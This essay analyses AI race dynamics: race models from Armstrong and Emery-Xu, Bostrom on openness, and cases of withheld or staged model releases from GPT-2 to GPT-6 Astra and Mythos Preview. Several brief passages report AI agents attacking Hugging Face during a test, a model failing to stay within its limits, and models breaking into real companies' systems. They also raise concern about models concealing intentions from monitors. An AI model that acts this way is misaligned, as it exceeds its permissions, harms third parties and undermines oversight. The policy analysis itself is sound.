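The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5. The other team then gets 0.1 whether it overtakes (0.5 − 0.4) or loses (0.5 × 0.2), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the other team would get almost 0.2 by overtaking and 0.12 by losing, so it would overtake. Halving the lead to 0.2 lowers the leader's safety to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

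One argument for holding a model back is that if a release lets a rival copy half of the leader's advantage, it also halves the leader's safety. This assumes that the leader will spend any extra lead on precautions, because in the model of the race a team gains nothing by winning earlier than it has to. A real company earns revenue by being early, and might use a longer lead to get further ahead.

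Holding a model back could also increase enmity. Suppose a release would cut the leader's lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and leave enmity at 0.4. Holding the model back preserves the lead, but rivals then expect to be shut out of the benefits, and enmity rises to 0.8. The leader's safety is 0.5 in both cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams, but some of those steps require giving up part of the lead.

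### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races that differ in what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, teams differ more in capability, and cutting corners makes less difference to who wins. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
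|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0% | 7% | 13% |

According to the paper's summary, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but a company already knows how good its own models are, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. Telling teams about each other's capabilities lowers the risk when μ is 1 but doubles or nearly doubles it when μ is 3.

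When a team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners if it is weak. The winner is weak only if both teams are, which soon becomes rare as μ rises. When both capabilities are public, the teams cut corners whenever the race is close, and two strong teams can be as close as two weak ones.

Having five teams instead of two raises the 59% in the top row to 79%, because the runner-up is likely to be closer. Publishing a model's weights could also raise the figure if it lets more developers work near the frontier.

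In this model the team with the highest score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it. They gave each of two states a chance of winning that depends on the gap between their scores:

probability that the state with the higher score wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × gap))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a better score leads to victory. With a gap of 0.2, the leading state wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. As *m* becomes very large, luck stops mattering and the leader's safety again equals the lead divided by the enmity.

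Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is low, but can be more dangerous when it is high. In the example they plotted, the order reverses at a decisiveness (*m*) of 6. Rivals who learn from disclosure that they are far apart compete less. Those who learn that they are close drop precautions to get ahead, but only if a slightly better score is likely to win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear.

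So disclosure should be safest while a technology is immature or one developer is far ahead, and most dangerous near the end of a close race. AI companies are usually only months apart, which should make disclosure more dangerous. Nobody has measured how much a company gains by finishing first. If several companies can reach the same capability within months and all profit from it, a small lead is worth much less than in the model of the race, where there is a single prize.

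### Sputnik, the missile gap and South Africa's bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases from military history.

| | Small gap between rivals | Large gap, or a gap believed to be large |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities public | Space race: more risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: less risk |
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: less risk | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: more risk |

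President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority before the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December and succeeding less than four months after Sputnik. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. Its rivals didn't know how far it had got, and they didn't race to match it.

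In the missile case, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. Better information in 1961 showed that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

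Emery-Xu and colleagues think the risky build-up might not have happened if the Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. But the Soviets had no lead to prove, so accurate information would have helped by showing the Americans that the United States was ahead. Announcing a powerful model that outsiders can't examine carries a similar risk, because rivals may respond to the claim rather than to the real gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their four historical cases to fit their theoretical model, so the cases show how each effect might work but not how often it does.

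A large lead can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result for very hostile rivals as a larger gap making the race more dangerous. A company that protects its lead could therefore make a desperate rival more reckless, which is the opposite of what happens in the two-team race.

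The loser of a race can also cause an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome in their model, both states took fewer precautions, because each bore the full burden of its own but got only part of the benefit. This version fits AI better, because a developer can cause harm without winning any race or releasing anything. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

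### Code, capabilities and safety methods

A company can publish some of its work and withhold the rest. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of openness and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Sharing code and scientific ideas makes the race closer. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them can work near the frontier and the leader finds it harder to pause. Bostrom gives the example of a safety method that needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. A company with a lead of two to six months, the range Yann LeCun gave in 2023, would use up its whole lead on that work. Some safety methods might also make an AI worse at its job. If a safe system runs 100 times slower than an unsafe one, a company can use it and stay ahead only while nobody else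 is close.

He thinks openness about safety techniques is good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders can correct a developer's optimism. This optimism probably distorts the developer's view of safety more than its view of capability, since an AI that can't do a task fails visibly. Openness about a company's goals and governance also helps, because rivals who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to hurry.

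Being open about what an AI model can do helps governments and the public prepare, but in some models of AI races it makes competitors take more risks. Christiano argued for sharing this information largely because of how much the public would learn, which the race models leave out.

Ideas that a company publishes long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread anyway by the time they mattered, so early openness does little harm. A company might therefore publish freely at first and become secretive later. But Bostrom points out that early openness doesn't guarantee that the company will share the benefits of advanced AI, because it can reverse the policy. OpenAI began with openness as part of its identity and later gave it up.

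### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI tried a staged release with its language model GPT-2. In February 2019, the company said it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version about a twelfth of the size and a paper describing the method. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

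Rivals kept working on similar models during OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI had said in February that other researchers could reproduce its results, and that its policy would limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its plan had some influence on other groups, since OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI had also adopted staged releases.

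GPT-2 is a poor test of complete secrecy, because OpenAI held back only the finished model. Anyone could read how it worked and see samples of its writing, and anyone with enough chips could train a similar model. The nine-month delay gave people time to discuss misuse, as OpenAI intended, but it didn't stop competitors from learning that larger language models were worth building.

Anthropic held back more in 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it generally didn't publish capabilities work because it didn't want to speed up progress. It began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

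There is no sign that holding Claude back slowed anyone down. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a code red within weeks. But Anthropic may have delayed that reaction. If Claude had come out that spring or summer and been as popular as ChatGPT, Google might have reorganised several months sooner. It is doubtful that Claude would have been that popular, since Anthropic was a small company that few people had heard of.

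In the formula that counts rivals' responses, holding Claude back kept *a*₂, the acceleration of rivals, near zero until another company made a similar release. Such a delay has some value, but one company can't make it last. This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in appearing careful. By releasing Claude when it did, Anthropic also joined the race it had hoped not to speed up.

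OpenAI used a narrower kind of secrecy in September 2024, when it released o1-preview but hid the model's full reasoning from users. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI did this mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning itself, which could teach a model to conceal bad intentions, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on the reasoning. Hiding it may have made copying harder, but DeepSeek released R1 only four months later.

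### Mythos Preview and the two Astras

By 2026, developers were holding models back mainly because of the harm the models could do to computer systems. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not offer it to the public. The company said the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

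Competitors couldn't test or copy the model freely, but they learned from Anthropic's announcement that such abilities were possible. Five months later, OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, which it classified as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI must have been working on similar capabilities for some time, so the announcement probably did not start the project. The restriction gave defenders a head start, which was its stated purpose, but it did not make OpenAI stop developing these capabilities.

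OpenAI held back less of Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Paying customers could still use the model for other work. This kind of restriction addresses misuse, but rivals still face most of the pressure because they can see what Astra does, lose customers to it and try to learn from its answers.

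Reuters, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Two days later Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first. Google must have been developing Argon before the report, so the timing shows only that OpenAI's decision did not lead Google to cancel the announcement.

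Anthropic delayed training its next model that autumn. It had also found that its own models had broken into the systems of real companies, and Amodei had called for a slower pace before the news about GPT-6.1. The incidents explain both companies' caution at least as well as the possibility that one company's restraint encouraged the other's.

There is no clear evidence in any of these cases that a rival slowed down because a competitor had held a model back. This does not show that holding back has no effect, because nobody can observe the reactions a company prevents by keeping quiet about a model. An announced restriction is easier to study, but the announcement also gives rivals a reason to work harder.

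A company that accepts the reasoning in Pachocki's essay can shelve a release and still have strong reasons to carry on with the research. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But he also writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because it believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI.

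### What outsiders miss

A company can still use a model it withholds from customers to write code, run experiments and help design the model's successor. Willison guessed that OpenAI's staff got Astra in late July, about five weeks before customers did. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic depended partly on unreleased models.

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and the public hearing of it. This delay keeps the public somewhat behind even when progress is steady, and would leave it much further behind if AI research sped up. The table shows how far a secret model would be ahead of what the public knows about, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has recently risen by about 14 points a year.

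| Delay | 14 points a year | 28 points a year | 42 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 21 | 31.5 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 24 points apart. The public could face a larger jump than that in a single announcement if a developer delayed release by nine months and progress ran at three times the recent rate. The developer would have seen gradual improvement throughout. Secrecy can therefore make a slow takeoff feel fast to the public, and take away the time to adapt that society would have under the early-gains claim.

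The essay predicts that company leaders will keep quiet for longer as the stakes rise, because they will fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and competitors racing harder to catch up. A few dozen people might then be responsible for checking whether the world's most powerful AI was safe, and an equally small group for deciding which of their warnings to take seriously. The writer thinks the most likely result is that the AI has dangerous faults and the people in charge believe it is safe. Even if it were safe, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

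Telling only the president would not solve this. The essay predicts that companies would tell the president partly to protect themselves, because a president who already knew about the project would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. A commenter on the essay doubted that wider disclosure would help either. He expected the government to take control of the technology, which would shift power from the company's leaders to the president, and he saw no existing way for humanity as a whole to choose what goals such an AI should have.

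Others doubt that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret. A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* thought the idea implied a sudden jump in capability, which seemed unlikely because they expected a lot of competition in the field. If several companies have similar capabilities, one that hides its progress for a year may see a rival announce the same thing. That limits how long secrecy can last, but even a few months might matter if AI were improving several times faster than it is now.

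### Does transparency speed up rivals?

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that competitors will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. Its author used to believe that announcing milestones would make them race harder. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of unannounced milestones through spying, much as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while most of the US Congress did not. He thinks secrecy would keep the news mainly from the American public.

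He proposes that companies disclose a great deal without publishing their weights. Once their models passed set scores, they would have to post the results of their best internal systems. They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they used internally, and publish their argument that each was safe. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for faults.

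One reader objected that American companies probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Sharing test results and giving thousands of researchers access to a model could show competitors which line of research was working, help them raise money and let them train on the model's answers. And if companies that guard their secrets well also spend more on safety, forcing them to share would mainly help the careless ones.

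Another reader replied that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss reports of rapid progress as hype unless a credible source confirms them. A rule that applied to every company would also have different effects from one company's decision to be open. Such a rule could speed up the field by spreading ideas, or slow investment by making secret methods less valuable. The reader who had raised the objection thought such second-order effects were hard to trust, and gave a 2–20% chance that public pressure would make companies spend less on safety.

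The claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can is too strong. Google had plenty of room to speed up when ChatGPT appeared. In the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were deliberately holding back some of their work, and news of a competitor's breakthrough could tempt them to speed up.

However, competitors learn a lot even when a company says nothing, because researchers change jobs and details leak. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* describes a leak about Astra's design that briefly made the model look even harder to monitor than it was. Pachocki hurried to correct the misunderstanding. It might have started a race to the bottom in which rivals also gave up on designs that people can monitor. As with the missile gap, an accurate account from the developer was safer than a partial leak.

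Companies thus already know more about each other than governments and ordinary people know about them. Disclosing what a model can do should therefore inform outsiders more than it speeds up the race, especially if the company keeps its methods and weights private. Disclosure is likely to speed up the race more when it surprises rivals, or when detailed results point them to a method they had not tried.

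Independent evaluators could reduce the conflict further. If they had full access to internal models, they could warn a government about a sudden advance without telling competitors how the company had achieved it. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have given them only partial access. Evaluators would also need permission to report unannounced capabilities, because otherwise a government might learn of them only at release, months after the company began using them.
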